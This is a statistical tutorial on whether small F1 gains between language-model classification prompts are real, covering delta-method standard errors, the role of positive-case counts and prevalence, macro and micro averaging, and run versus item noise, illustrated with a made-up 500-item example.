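# Testing whether small F1 differences between language-model prompts are real

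## F1 scores and the comparison of two prompts

Large language models can sort texts into categories from written instructions, so researchers don't have to train a classifier first. For example, a psychologist can ask a model whether a diary entry expresses a negative belief about its writer, and a political scientist can ask which policy area a bill belongs to. The prompt consists of the instructions and any accompanying definitions and examples. Because the answers depend on the wording, people usually write several prompts, try each on texts that human coders have already labelled, and keep the prompt whose answers agree best with the human labels. They usually measure this agreement with the F1 score, a number between 0 and 1.

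Suppose a developer rewrites a prompt and F1 rises from 0.632 to 0.680. Most people would call the new prompt better without checking further. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) described a "highest number is best" mentality in language-model testing, in which companies print the top score in bold and do not necessarily check it for statistical significance. Developers' targets often take the same form. Anthropic's guide for people who build on its models, *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, gives an F1 of at least 0.85 on 10,000 Twitter posts, "a 5% improvement over our current baseline", as an example of a good target.

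After the first draft of a prompt, further work also mostly yields gains of a few points. Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, tried every combination of three ingredients (descriptions of the labels, short clarifying notes, and worked examples) on two classification tasks. Adding a first ingredient brought the largest gain, while adding more tended to help little and sometimes lowered the score. A small gain, like the one from 0.632 to 0.680, may be luck, and judging whether it is requires the counts behind the scores.

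### From gold labels to F1

A test item is one text to classify. Its gold label is the answer that the human coders settled on, which the comparison takes as correct. (Coders err too, but that is a separate problem.) A positive case is an item whose gold label is the class of interest, usually the rare one. Each answer from the model then falls into one of four groups:

- a true positive (TP) is a positive case that the model labels positive;
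- a false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a negative item that the model labels positive;
- a false negative (FN) is a positive case that the model misses;
- a true negative (TN) is a negative item that the model labels negative.

Precision is the share of the model's positive answers that are right, TP/(TP+FP). Recall is the share of the positive cases that the model finds, TP/(TP+FN). F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2/(1/precision + 1/recall). Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020), in *F∗: An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure*, put the counts into that expression and obtained a simpler one:

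F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The running example is a made-up test set of 500 items, 50 of which are positive. The same model classifies every item once under prompt A and once under prompt B.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 30 | 33 |
| False positives | 15 | 14 |
| False negatives | 20 | 17 |
| True negatives | 435 | 436 |
| Precision | 0.667 | 0.702 |
| Recall | 0.600 | 0.660 |
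| Accuracy | 0.930 | 0.938 |
| F1 | 0.632 | 0.680 |

The whole gain comes from three more positives found and one fewer false alarm. The three positives raise F1 from 60/95 (0.632) to 66/98 (0.673), and having one fewer false alarm adds the last 0.007. If the model had also missed those three texts under prompt B, its F1 would have been 0.638.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, barely differs between the two prompts, and it is a poor guide here. A model that answered "no" to every item would have an accuracy of 0.90 but an F1 of 0, because it would find no positive cases. A model that answered "yes" to every item would have a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.10. The ordinary average of those two values is 0.55, but F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the smaller value and comes out at 0.18. Researchers therefore prefer F1 when positives are rare.

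The F1 formula leaves out true negatives. If 5,000 easy negative texts were added to the example and all classified correctly, prompt A's accuracy would rise to 0.994 while its F1 stayed at 0.632. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) lists this among the measure's flaws, but grants that F1 is not unreasonable for someone who cares about only one class. Hand and colleagues think the omission is appropriate in areas such as fraud detection, where the number of unflagged legitimate transactions may be huge, but less so in medical diagnosis, where correct answers on both classes can matter.

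Because F1 ignores true negatives, prompt A's score depends on only 65 of the 500 texts, the 50 positive cases and the 15 false alarms. Removing the other 435 would not change the score, so the size of the test set can make a comparison of prompts look better supported than it is.

F1 also does not show what kind of errors a model makes. A prompt with 35 true positives, 15 misses and 26 false alarms would score 0.631, almost the same as A, despite eleven more false alarms. Anyone who reports F1 should also give these counts.

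### Sample, population and standard error

People have already classified these 500 texts, so the developer wants to know how the two prompts would do on future texts. Statisticians call that larger collection the population, and the 500 texts a sample from it. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) describes a reported score as an approximation of the score we would get from an infinite supply of texts, each with a machine label and a human label. By chance, a classifier with a recall of 0.90 in the sample may have a much lower recall in the population.

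This reasoning assumes that the items are roughly a random sample, but often they are not. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduce language-model benchmarks (standard test sets) and found that 17.1% of them sampled items randomly. If the labelled texts differ in kind from the texts the prompts will later be used on, no formula will correct the comparison.

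*New Report: Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population, because estimates for the population include the added uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test. People who choose a prompt for future use are nearly always making a claim about the wider population.

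The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. For a plain proportion s measured on n items, it is √(s(1−s)/n). Prompt A's accuracy of 0.93 on 500 items therefore has a standard error of about 0.011. F1 is not a plain proportion, so its standard error has to be calculated differently.

A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. In the simplest version, it runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above, which for prompt A's accuracy means 0.908 to 0.952. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) explains that the 95% describes the method, meaning that if researchers repeated the study many times in the same manner, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals,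 and power*, list 25 common errors, including the claim that a particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. Any one interval either contains it or does not.

A confidence interval can also describe a difference. Prompt B leads by 0.049, and by the simple recipe the interval around that lead stays above zero only if the standard error of the lead is below 0.025. That is a demanding figure. Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, compared prompts for detecting gratitude in Reddit posts, on a set with 142 positive cases, nearly three times as many as in the example. The standard errors of their single F1 scores still came to between 0.02 and 0.04. (The standard error of a difference is another quantity, and a smaller one when the two prompts succeed and fail on many of the same items.)

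Published F1 leads of about this size have turned out to be uncertain when someone computed the interval. In *PaperCritic* (2026), a model trained to judge the soundness of scientific papers beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by 5.82 points of F1 on 100 test papers. The 95% interval for that lead runs from −0.75 to +12.62 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight deficit to a lead twice as large. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) tested clinical models that read both text and images. Adding a person's own brain scan and some related text to the prompt raised F1 for all four models examined on one dataset, but each gain was below 0.06 and all four intervals included zero. Gains in all four models may still hint at a real effect, but no single gain would be enough to establish one.

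### The null hypothesis and the p-value

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, here that prompts A and B have the same F1 in the population. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis and all the calculation's other assumptions were true. A small p-value means that the data would be unusual if the two prompts had the same F1.

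The p-value depends on the standard error as much as on the difference. In an example from Greenland and colleagues, two trials both observe a difference of exactly 3, but the p-value is 0.13 in the trial with a standard error of 2 and 0.003 in the trial with a standard error of 1. A gain in F1 reported without a standard error could therefore have a high or a low p-value.

By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is at or below 0.05 and use a two-sided test, which counts large differences in either direction. Someone who asks only whether prompt B is better than prompt A might prefer a one-sided test, and Greenland and colleagues reject the rule that tests must always be two-sided. But the two-sided test is the safer default for prompts, since a rewritten prompt can easily score lower than the original.

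The 0.05 cut-off has no deep justification. According to Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, the statistician Ronald Fisher first proposed a level like 0.05 as a sign that a result deserved further attention. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson then built a decision rule with a threshold fixed in advance, which limits how often the rule rejects a true null hypothesis over many uses. Modern practice blends the two ideas. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016), in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, published by the American Statistical Association, quote a professor's explanation that colleges teach 0.05 because journals use it, and people use it because colleges taught it.

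*PaperCritic*'s model had a significant lead of 6.03 points over Claude Opus 5, with an interval from +0.32 to +11.82. Its lead over DeepSeek was only a fifth of a point smaller but was not significant. That gap is too small to treat the two leads as different findings. The separate intervals for PaperCritic's model and Claude Opus 5 overlap even though the interval for their difference excludes zero, so comparing two intervals by eye is not a test of the difference.

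A p-value can be misread in several ways, most of which make the new prompt look better than the evidence warrants. The calculation behind a p-value of 0.03 assumes that the prompts are equally good, so the result does not mean there is a 3% chance that they are. It also does not guarantee that a second test will agree. If the prompts are equally good, a test on fresh items has only a 3% chance of producing a p-value of 0.03 or less. If the true gain equals the observed one, a repeat of the same design has an even chance of producing a larger p-value.

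Statistical significance does not measure the size of a difference either. On a test set as large as the 10,000 posts in Anthropic's guide, a gain too small to matter might be significant. With 50 positive cases, the more common mistake is probably to conclude from a p-value above 0.05 that two prompts perform alike, because a small test can miss a real improvement.

Expertise gives limited protection against these errors. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret p-values and confidence intervals, with more than 15,000 participants in total. They found widespread misunderstanding in every group, including statisticians and teachers of research methods. Confidence intervals reduced some of the errors, but many remained.

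### How often papers report uncertainty

Most comparisons of scores don't include a p-value at all. Anglin searched PsycINFO, a database of psychological research, for peer-reviewed articles that used large language models and reported measures such as precision, recall or F1. Fewer than half gave a confidence interval or standard error. The search was informal, so the figure is rough, but a larger review by Bean and colleagues also found that few articles did this kind of analysis. Of its 445 articles, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The problem is older than current models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, cites a 2018 survey of computational linguistics papers that found significance testing "routinely ignored or misapplied".

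F1 itself may be part of the explanation. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) remarks that F1 comes from machine learning, where statistical tests do not usually accompany it, and that familiar tests such as the t-test do not apply to a composite measure. A researcher who knows only the textbook tests therefore has no ready way to test a difference in F1.

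### Where chance enters

Chance can produce a gain like B's in three ways. First, the model may answer the same prompt differently on a second run, so B may have scored higher only because its run was luckier. Gunes and colleagues saw answers vary between identical requests even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Second, the 50 positive cases may happen to include a few texts that suit B's wording, while another 50 would have suited A's. Third, B may have been chosen as the best of many prompts. Anglin and colleagues generated 50 prompts for each psychological concept and kept the one with the highest F1. Because this method favours lucky prompts as well as good ones, they then scored the chosen prompts on texts they had not used to choose them.

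## How the number of positive cases limits the precision of F1

The standard error of an F1 score depends much more on the number of positive cases than on the size of the test set.

### A ratio of counts

Accuracy is the mean of item scores, where each item scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, which is why the formula √(s(1−s)/n) works for it. F1 is a ratio, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator changes with the model's answers. The denominator equals the number of texts the model labels positive plus the number that really are positive, so when the model finds one more positive case, the numerator grows by 2 and the denominator by 1.

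Putting prompt A's F1 into the accuracy formula anyway gives a standard error of √(0.632 × 0.368/500), or 0.022. Adding 10,000 easy negatives would shrink that to 0.005, even though the score would still depend on the same 65 texts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the central limit theorem (averages of many independent values are roughly normally distributed) does not apply directly to such a score. They mention that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models omitted confidence intervals for measures that are not simple averages.

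### The delta method

The delta method avoids this problem by approximating F1 as a linear function of the counts near their observed values. It combines the slope of F1 with respect to each count with the variability of the counts to estimate the variance of F1. Bowyer and colleagues derive the result for F1 in an appendix. Here, F is the F1 score and D is 2TP + FP + FN.

1. Assume that each text falls independently into one of the four groups, with fixed probabilities. The four counts then follow a multinomial distribution, which is the binomial distribution extended to more than two outcomes.
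2. Find the slopes. One more true positive changes F1 by about 2(1−F)/D, and one more false positive or false negative changes it by about −F/D. One more true negative changes nothing, so its slope is 0.
3. Combine them. For multinomial counts, the variance of F1 is approximately the sum of count × slope² over the four groups, minus (the sum of count × slope)²/n.

The subtracted term is zero. Since 2TP = F·D and FP + FN = (1−F)·D, the true positives contribute F(1−F) to the sum of count × slope, and the errors contribute −F(1−F). What remains is 2F(1−F)²/D + F²(1−F)/D, which simplifies to F(1−F)(2−F)/D. The standard error is its square root:

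SE(F1) = √( F(1−F)(2−F) / (2TP + FP + FN) )

The total number of texts, n, cancels out of the formula. For prompt A, D is 95 and the standard error is √(0.632 × 0.368 × 1.368/95), or 0.058. The standard error for prompt B is 0.054. Both are larger than B's lead of 0.049, though the lead has its own standard error.

Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023) reach the same figure in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, using a method that makes it easier to see that true negatives are irrelevant. They consider only the texts that are positive or that the model labels positive, and calculate the share that are true positives. For prompt A this is 30/65, or 0.462. This share, which Hand and colleagues call F*, is a simple proportion, so the usual formula for a proportion gives it a standard error of 0.062. F1 equals 2F*/(1+F*), and when F* is 0.462, F1 changes 0.94 times as fast as F*. The standard error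 of F1 is therefore 0.94 × 0.062, or 0.058.

*Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* used the delta method to compute confidence intervals around F1. Delta-method intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few positives, and Bowyer and colleagues advise against them on small test sets, but the formula gives a quick, rough estimate of the uncertainty.

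### Influence values

The slopes in step 2 are also the influence values of the individual test items, meaning the amount by which each item pushes F1 up or down, to a first approximation. For prompt A they are:

| Group | Items | Influence value of one item | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 30 | +0.0078 | 54% |
| False negatives | 20 | −0.0066 | 26% |
| False positives | 15 | −0.0066 | 20% |
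| True negatives | 435 | 0 | 0% |

The 500 values add up to zero, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the standard error, 0.058. Multiplying each value by 500 and adding 0.632 gives a per-item score of 4.51 for a true positive, −2.69 for an error and 0.63 for a true negative. The mean of these scores is 0.632, and the usual formula for the standard error of a mean again gives 0.058. Formulas for averages therefore work for F1, provided they use these scores.

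The same approach works for many other statistics. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) describes estimators that behave in large samples like an average of contributions from single observations, so the central limit theorem gives their variance. It advises reporting the unit over which those contributions were averaged, which in the example is a text. If each writer had supplied several texts, the texts would not be independent, and the influence values should be summed for each writer before squaring.

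Influence values also show that a few texts can move F1. When the model finds a previously missed positive case, the text's influence value goes from −F/D to 2(1−F)/D, so F1 rises by (2−F)/D, about 1.4 points (hundredths of F1). One extra false alarm lowers F1 by about 0.7 points. For prompt B's changes, this approximation gives a gain of 5.0 points, compared with an actual gain of 4.9.

### More positives or more texts

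The positive cases make up only a tenth of the texts but account for 80% of the variance in the table. Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, use a version of the delta method that separates the two sources of variance more cleanly. They hold the number of positives fixed, as a researcher might when building a test set, and treat true positives and false alarms as independent binomial counts. For prompt A this gives a standard error of 0.056, slightly lower because the number of positives no longer varies. About four-fifths of the variance comes from recall, which is estimated from 50 texts and has a standard error of 0.069.

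Adding easy negatives to a test set does not make the F1 estimate more precise. In *Performance metrics in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000 while keeping 90 true positives and 20 errors. F1 stayed at 0.900, and by the formula above its standard error would stay at 0.022.

If recall, the false-alarm rate and the share of positives stay as they are for prompt A, the standard error is about 0.41 divided by the square root of the number of positives. That gives 0.041 with 100 positives, 0.029 with 200 and 0.020 with 400. Halving the standard error therefore takes four times as many positives, and a random sample with 10% positives needs ten labelled texts for each one. Anglin also distinguishes the number of positives from the number of labelled texts when planning a test of recall. If the expected recall is 0.90 and the 90%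 interval should extend no more than 0.05 to either side, a researcher needs 99 positives. That means 396 labelled texts if 25% of them are positive, and 990 if 10% are, as in the running example.

### The effect of prevalence

Prevalence is the share of positive cases among the texts. It affects the value of F1 as well as its precision. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) rewrites F1 in terms of rates, which makes the dependence visible. With r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate (the share of negative texts that the model labels positive), the formula becomes:

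F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f × negatives/positives)

Prompt A has a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 15/450, or 1 in 30. The table shows what those rates would give at other prevalences, and does the same for an example classifier from Baygin and colleagues with a recall of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10.

| Prevalence | F1 of prompt A | F1 of the classifier from Baygin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
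| 1% | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 25% | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.84 |

Going from 10% to 50% positives adds 0.10 to prompt A's score, twice prompt B's lead, even though the model treats positive and negative texts exactly as before. The change also reverses the order of the two classifiers. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) also found such reversals and notes that a researcher could choose the prevalence at which a favoured classifier wins. A higher F1 on one dataset does not mean that the dataset is easier. *Anomaly Detection* (2021) obtained a higher F1 on a hard toy dataset than on an easy one just by changing the share of anomalies.

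Prevalence is the same for two prompts tested on the same texts, so their F1 scores are comparable in this respect, but which prompt scores higher may change if they are used where positives are rarer. Scores from sets with different prevalence are not comparable. *Steering LLMs?* proposes a calibrated F1, which keeps the measured recall and false-alarm rate but replaces the observed prevalence with a fixed reference value. This assumes that neither rate changes with prevalence, and Baygin and colleagues caution that this is rarely true in real data.

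If extra positives were collected until the test set had 250 positives and 250 negatives, the standard error of F1 at prompt A's rates would fall to 0.025, but the score would describe a population in which half of the texts are positive. Converting the score back to 10% prevalence multiplies the weight of each false alarm by nine, which raises the standard error to about 0.041. That is still better than 0.058 for the same amount of labelling, provided the extra positives are typical of positives in general.

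Some researchers would replace F1 with a measure that does not depend on prevalence. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) studies judges, usually language models that grade other models' answers, which are used to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. For this purpose the paper recommends balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of negatives labelled correctly. In one of its cases, with 83 positives among 1,000 items, one judge has the higher F1 (0.47 against 0.45) and the other has the higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). The F1 lead is weak evidence of a real difference, since by the delta method each F1 score has a standard error of about 0.04.

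Balanced accuracy also needs enough positive cases to be precise. Prompt A's balanced accuracy is 0.783 with a standard error of 0.035, and prompt B leads by only 0.031. Nearly all of that standard error comes from measuring recall on the same 50 positive texts.

### Undefined scores

When the model labels no text positive, precision is 0/0 and therefore undefined. F1 is still defined if the test set contains a positive case, because its count form, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), is then 0 divided by the number of misses. The delta method fails when F1 is exactly 0 or 1 because it gives a standard error of 0. A prompt that happened to find all five positives in a test set, with no false positives, would therefore appear to have a perfectly certain score.

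F1 is undefined when there are no positive cases and the model predicts none, because true positives, false positives and false negatives are then all zero. The *f1_score* function in the Python library scikit-learn returns 0 by default and prints a warning, but its zero_division setting can make it return 1 or leave the case out of averages. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025), which compares marked translation errors, gives a score of 1 when both annotations are empty. Scores of 0 and 1 are both defensible, because the model made no mistake but also had no chance to find anything.

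F1 is undefined when the data contain no positives and the model produces no false alarms, so a value has to be chosen for that case. The choice hardly matters for one test set with 50 positives, but it matters when someone computes F1 on many small slices of the data, such as one per topic, and averages the results. Suppose 7 of 20 slices have no positives and no false alarms, and the other 13 average 0.63. The overall average is 0.41 if the empty slices count as 0, 0.76 if they count as 1, and 0.63 if they are left out. Adding up the counts across slices and computing F1 once avoids the problem.

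### Single-class, macro and micro F1

So far F1 has meant the score for the positive class, also called single-class or binary F1. Papers often report an average over classes instead, and the same answers can then produce very different numbers. Macro F1 is the plain mean of the F1 scores of all classes. Weighted F1 is also a mean over classes, but each class counts in proportion to its number of items. Micro F1 pools the true positives, false positives and false negatives of all classes before computing a single score. In the running example, with "positive" and "negative" as the two classes, the results are:

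| Score | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, positive class | 0.632 | 0.680 | 0.049 |
| F1, negative class | 0.961 | 0.966 | 0.004 |
| Macro F1 | 0.796 | 0.823 | 0.027 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.928 | 0.937 | 0.009 |
| Micro F1 | 0.930 | 0.938 | 0.008 |

Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that micro F1 equals accuracy whenever each item has exactly one label and all classes are counted. The textbook standard error of a proportion is therefore correct for micro F1 in such tasks, but not if the researcher leaves out the negative class, as scikit-learn allows.

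"Macro F1" can refer to two formulas. The more common one averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. The results can differ by as much as 0.5, according to Opitz, so a paper should state which formula it used. Software settings also affect the score. Baygin and colleagues scored one set of predictions in which a third class never appeared. Macro F1 was 0.667 when the software took the list of classes from the data and 0.444 when the list included all three.

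Macro F1 is also the average most affected by a shortage of positives, because it gives a class with seven items the same weight as a class with seventy. *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores* (Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2021) extends the delta method to micro and macro F1 and illustrates it with 100 items in three classes of 7, 74 and 19. The class F1 scores are 0.308, 0.927 and 0.833, respectively. Macro F1 is 0.689 with a standard error of 0.065, and micro F1 is 0.87 with a standard error of 0.034.

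Most of the uncertainty in that macro score comes from the class with only seven texts. Its F1 has a standard error of 0.167 by the formula above, which becomes 0.056 when divided by three for the average. If switching prompts moved one of the seven texts from the largest class to its correct class, macro F1 would rise by about 4 points and micro F1 by 1.

For this reason, *Reproducible Synthetic Clinical Letters for Seizure Frequency Information Extraction* (2026), which had very few letters in some categories, reports several averages but relies mainly on micro F1. However, micro F1 can hide a failure on a rare class. In an example from Takahashi and colleagues, a classifier has a micro F1 of 0.87 but finds only two of the seven items in the smallest class. When the rare class is the one of interest, its own F1 should be the main result, reported with the number of positive cases in that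 class.

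## Variation between repeated runs of one prompt

Prompt A's standard error of 5.8 points includes random variation in both which texts the developer sampled and how the model answered them. Rerunning prompt A on the same texts isolates the variation in the model's answers.

### Why the same prompt gives different labels

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4 for some diary entry. At temperature 1 it answers "yes" in about 60% of runs. At temperature 0.2 it answers "yes" in 88% of runs, because a low temperature raises the probability of the more likely token. At temperature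 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

Repeated runs of one prompt often give different answers even at temperature 0. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, trace this to rounding. Graphics chips round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the last digits of the sum. (An ordinary computer gets either 0.6 or 0.6000000000000001 for 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3, depending on which pair it adds first.) Servers process many requests together in batches, and the order of operations can depend on what else is in the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities between runs, which can change the token chosen when two are almost tied.

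Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) name two further causes of variation in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards*, a study of removing patient identifiers from clinical notes. A cloud service may route identical requests to different kinds of hardware, and one changed token early in a long answer can change everything after it. Users also cannot always set the temperature to 0, and the cloud service in this study rejected that setting for Claude Opus 4.8. Providers can also update a model without changing its name, so two runs a month apart may use different models.

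Fu and colleagues measured how much token probabilities changed between runs of four open models on several kinds of chip. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 hardly changed. The changes were similar in size for all the models, so the researchers suggest that models differ in stability because some produce more mid-range probabilities or longer answers. In a classification task, texts that are clear-cut for the model should therefore get the same label every time, and most variation between runs should come from borderline texts.

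### Measured differences between runs

On some tasks, scores vary little between runs. In *LLM-Based Website Classification for Targeted Web Measurements*, Bozzolan, Calzavara and Cazzaro (2026) had five open models classify websites by category, by country, and by whether a government runs them. They ran each model five times on their own hardware at temperature 0, on samples of about 320 to 780 websites. The standard deviation of the scores between runs never exceeded 0.008. When the models saw only the web address, macro F1 was the same to three decimals in every run for 11 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. When the models could also visit the website, it varied in 14 of the 15. Each visit adds steps and text, which give two runs more chances to diverge.

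Palacios and colleagues ran their three best configurations five times each on ten notes containing 1,758 identifiers, at temperature 0 wherever the model allowed it. With one prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6, F1 had a standard deviation of 0.002. Adding a second, tightly structured pass raised that to 0.005. In the third configuration, Sonnet removed identifiers and Opus 4.8 then restored words that Sonnet had removed by mistake. Its F1 had a standard deviation of 0.018 and ranged from 0.890 to 0.942, because Opus restored far more words in some runs than in others and false alarms ranged from 116 to 327.

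All three configurations had a mean F1 between 0.906 and 0.908. Someone who ran each of them once could have seen the pipeline score more than 3 points above the single prompt or almost 2 points below it. An earlier two-pass design varied even more, with a standard deviation in F1 of 0.043 over three runs on all 100 notes, compared with 0.001 for a single prompt.

In *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis* (Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026), six models sorted 428 software issue reports into three classes: bugs that originate in the project, bugs that originate outside it, and reports that do not describe a bug. Each model ran three times with each of three prompts, at temperature 0.2. Depending on the model and prompt, all three runs agreed on between 81.5% and 97.2% of the reports. Agreement averaged 94.1% for bugs from inside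 the project but only 80.1% for bugs from outside it, which were also the hardest class. The models misclassified about half of the outside bugs. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless found that the overall scores depended little on any one run.

A total score can stay stable between runs while many individual answers change, because gains and losses average out over many questions. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) asked models the same multiple-choice questions ten times. On a benchmark of several thousand questions at temperature 0.3, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model had a mean accuracy of 0.590 with a standard deviation of 0.004, but it gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten on only 53% of the questions. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model did so on 98%.

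F1 can vary more between runs when a test set has only 50 positive cases, because there are fewer cases to average over. By the influence values in the previous section, one positive case that the model finds only half the time gives prompt A's F1 a standard deviation of 0.7 points, nearly the largest value that Bozzolan and colleagues observed. Twenty such cases would give 3.2 points. The smallest class in the issue reports has 107 items, about twice as many as the 50 positives in the running example, and the website figures are mostly averages over several classes. If the F1 of one class out of ten moves by 3 points and the others don't change, macro F1 moves by only 0.3. A small standard deviation on a large or balanced test set therefore doesn't show that F1 will be as stable for a rare class.

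Results are likely to be stable across runs when the model is large, the answer is short, the task takes only one request, and few texts lie near the border between classes. Long reasoning, web browsing, chains of several requests and an ambiguous definition of the positive class tend to make results less stable. A developer can often fix an ambiguous definition by editing the prompt.

### Run noise and item noise

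Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the law of total variance to separate the two kinds of luck:

total variance = variance between items of the average score + average variance between runs on the same item

Item noise arises because some texts are easier than others, so a different sample of texts would have given a different score. Run noise arises because a model can answer the same item differently on each run. If it answers an item correctly with probability p, the variance between runs on that item is p(1−p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer never changes. The variance of accuracy on n items is the variance of p between items plus the average of p(1−p) over items, all divided by n.

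For F1, influence values replace the correctness scores. With prompt A's values, finding a positive case instead of missing it raises the influence value by 1.44 points, and flagging a negative text lowers it by 0.66.

Suppose that, over many runs of prompt A, the model always finds 20 of the 50 positives, finds each of another 20 in half the runs, and never finds the last 10. Suppose it also flags each of 30 negatives in half the runs and never flags the other 420. An average run then has 30 true positives, 20 misses and 15 false alarms, which are the counts prompt A started with. Each positive that the model finds half the time adds 0.25 × 1.44², or 0.52 squared points, to the variance between runs. The table adds up all the contributions.

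| Items | Number | Run variance | Item variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positives the model always finds | 20 | 0 | 12.0 |
| Positives it finds half the time | 20 | 10.4 | 0.1 |
| Positives it never finds | 10 | 0 | 4.4 |
| Negatives it flags half the time | 30 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Negatives it never flags | 420 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 500 | 13.7 | 19.8 |

Run noise has a variance of 13.7 and a standard deviation of 3.7 points. Item noise has a variance of 19.8 and a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The variances add to 33.5, so the total standard deviation is 5.8 points. The delta method gave the same figure from the counts of a single run. Its standard error already includes run noise, so adding the spread between runs would count that noise twice.

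The opposite mistake is to use the spread between runs as the only error bar, which leaves out item noise. Wang criticises the confidence intervals of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for this reason. Scores can be uncertain even without run noise. If one model always gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another always gets 52, a different 100 questions could easily reverse the order. An error bar based only on run noise is enough only for a claim about the fixed set of test items, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are all published in advance.

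Run noise makes up a larger share of the total when two models are compared on the same items. A hard text is hard for both models, so much of the item noise cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Run noise does not cancel, because the two models' random draws are independent. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks and found that run noise in the difference was usually larger than item noise. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the item part of the standard error was typically less than half the run part. For two versions of one model saved during training and tested on programming tasks, the item part was about a sixth of the run part.

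Temperature also affects the balance between run noise and item noise. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of questions about computer code, run noise made up most of the total noise at temperature 0.8 and item noise made up most of it at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

These measurements all use correctness scores, and Wang leaves open whether they carry over to other kinds of score. The size of the noise does not. In the running example, the run noise of prompt A's accuracy is 0.7 points, a fifth of the run noise of its F1, because accuracy spreads the same 50 uncertain texts over all 500 items. The ordering may well carry over. Many of the same texts are probably hard for a model under either prompt, so much of the item noise should cancel in other scores too.

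### Estimating run noise from the individual answers

The standard deviation of F1 across a few runs is a very rough estimate of a prompt's run noise. If prompt A's true run noise is 3.7 points, the standard deviation of five F1 scores will fall between about 1.3 and 6.2 points in 95% of attempts. With three runs, the range is about 0.6 to 7.1 points.

The individual answers contain much more information, because every text is a small experiment of its own. If p is the share of runs in which the model labels a text positive, the run variance of F1 is approximately:

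((2−F)/D)² × (sum of p(1−p) over the positives) + (F/D)² × (sum of p(1−p) over the negatives)

As before, F is the F1 score and D is 2TP + FP + FN, here averaged over the runs. With few runs, p(1−p) is too small on average, so the result from K runs must be multiplied by K/(K−1).

With two runs, each text that the runs label differently (a discordant item) counts as one half, and every other text counts as zero. Two runs of prompt A would disagree on about 25 texts, 10 of them positives and 15 negatives. The run variance is then ½ × (10 × 1.44² + 15 × 0.66²), or 13.7 squared points, which again gives a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The estimate from a single pair of runs would typically be off by about 0.3 points, so two runs with their individual answers give a better estimate than five runs with only their totals.

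Wang makes the same point with a simulation of five runs of 100 questions, with answers decided by coin flips. The simulation estimates the same quantity from run totals and from individual answers, but the estimate from run totals had about 500 times the variance. Researchers who publish only one score per run leave out the individual answers needed for the more precise estimate.

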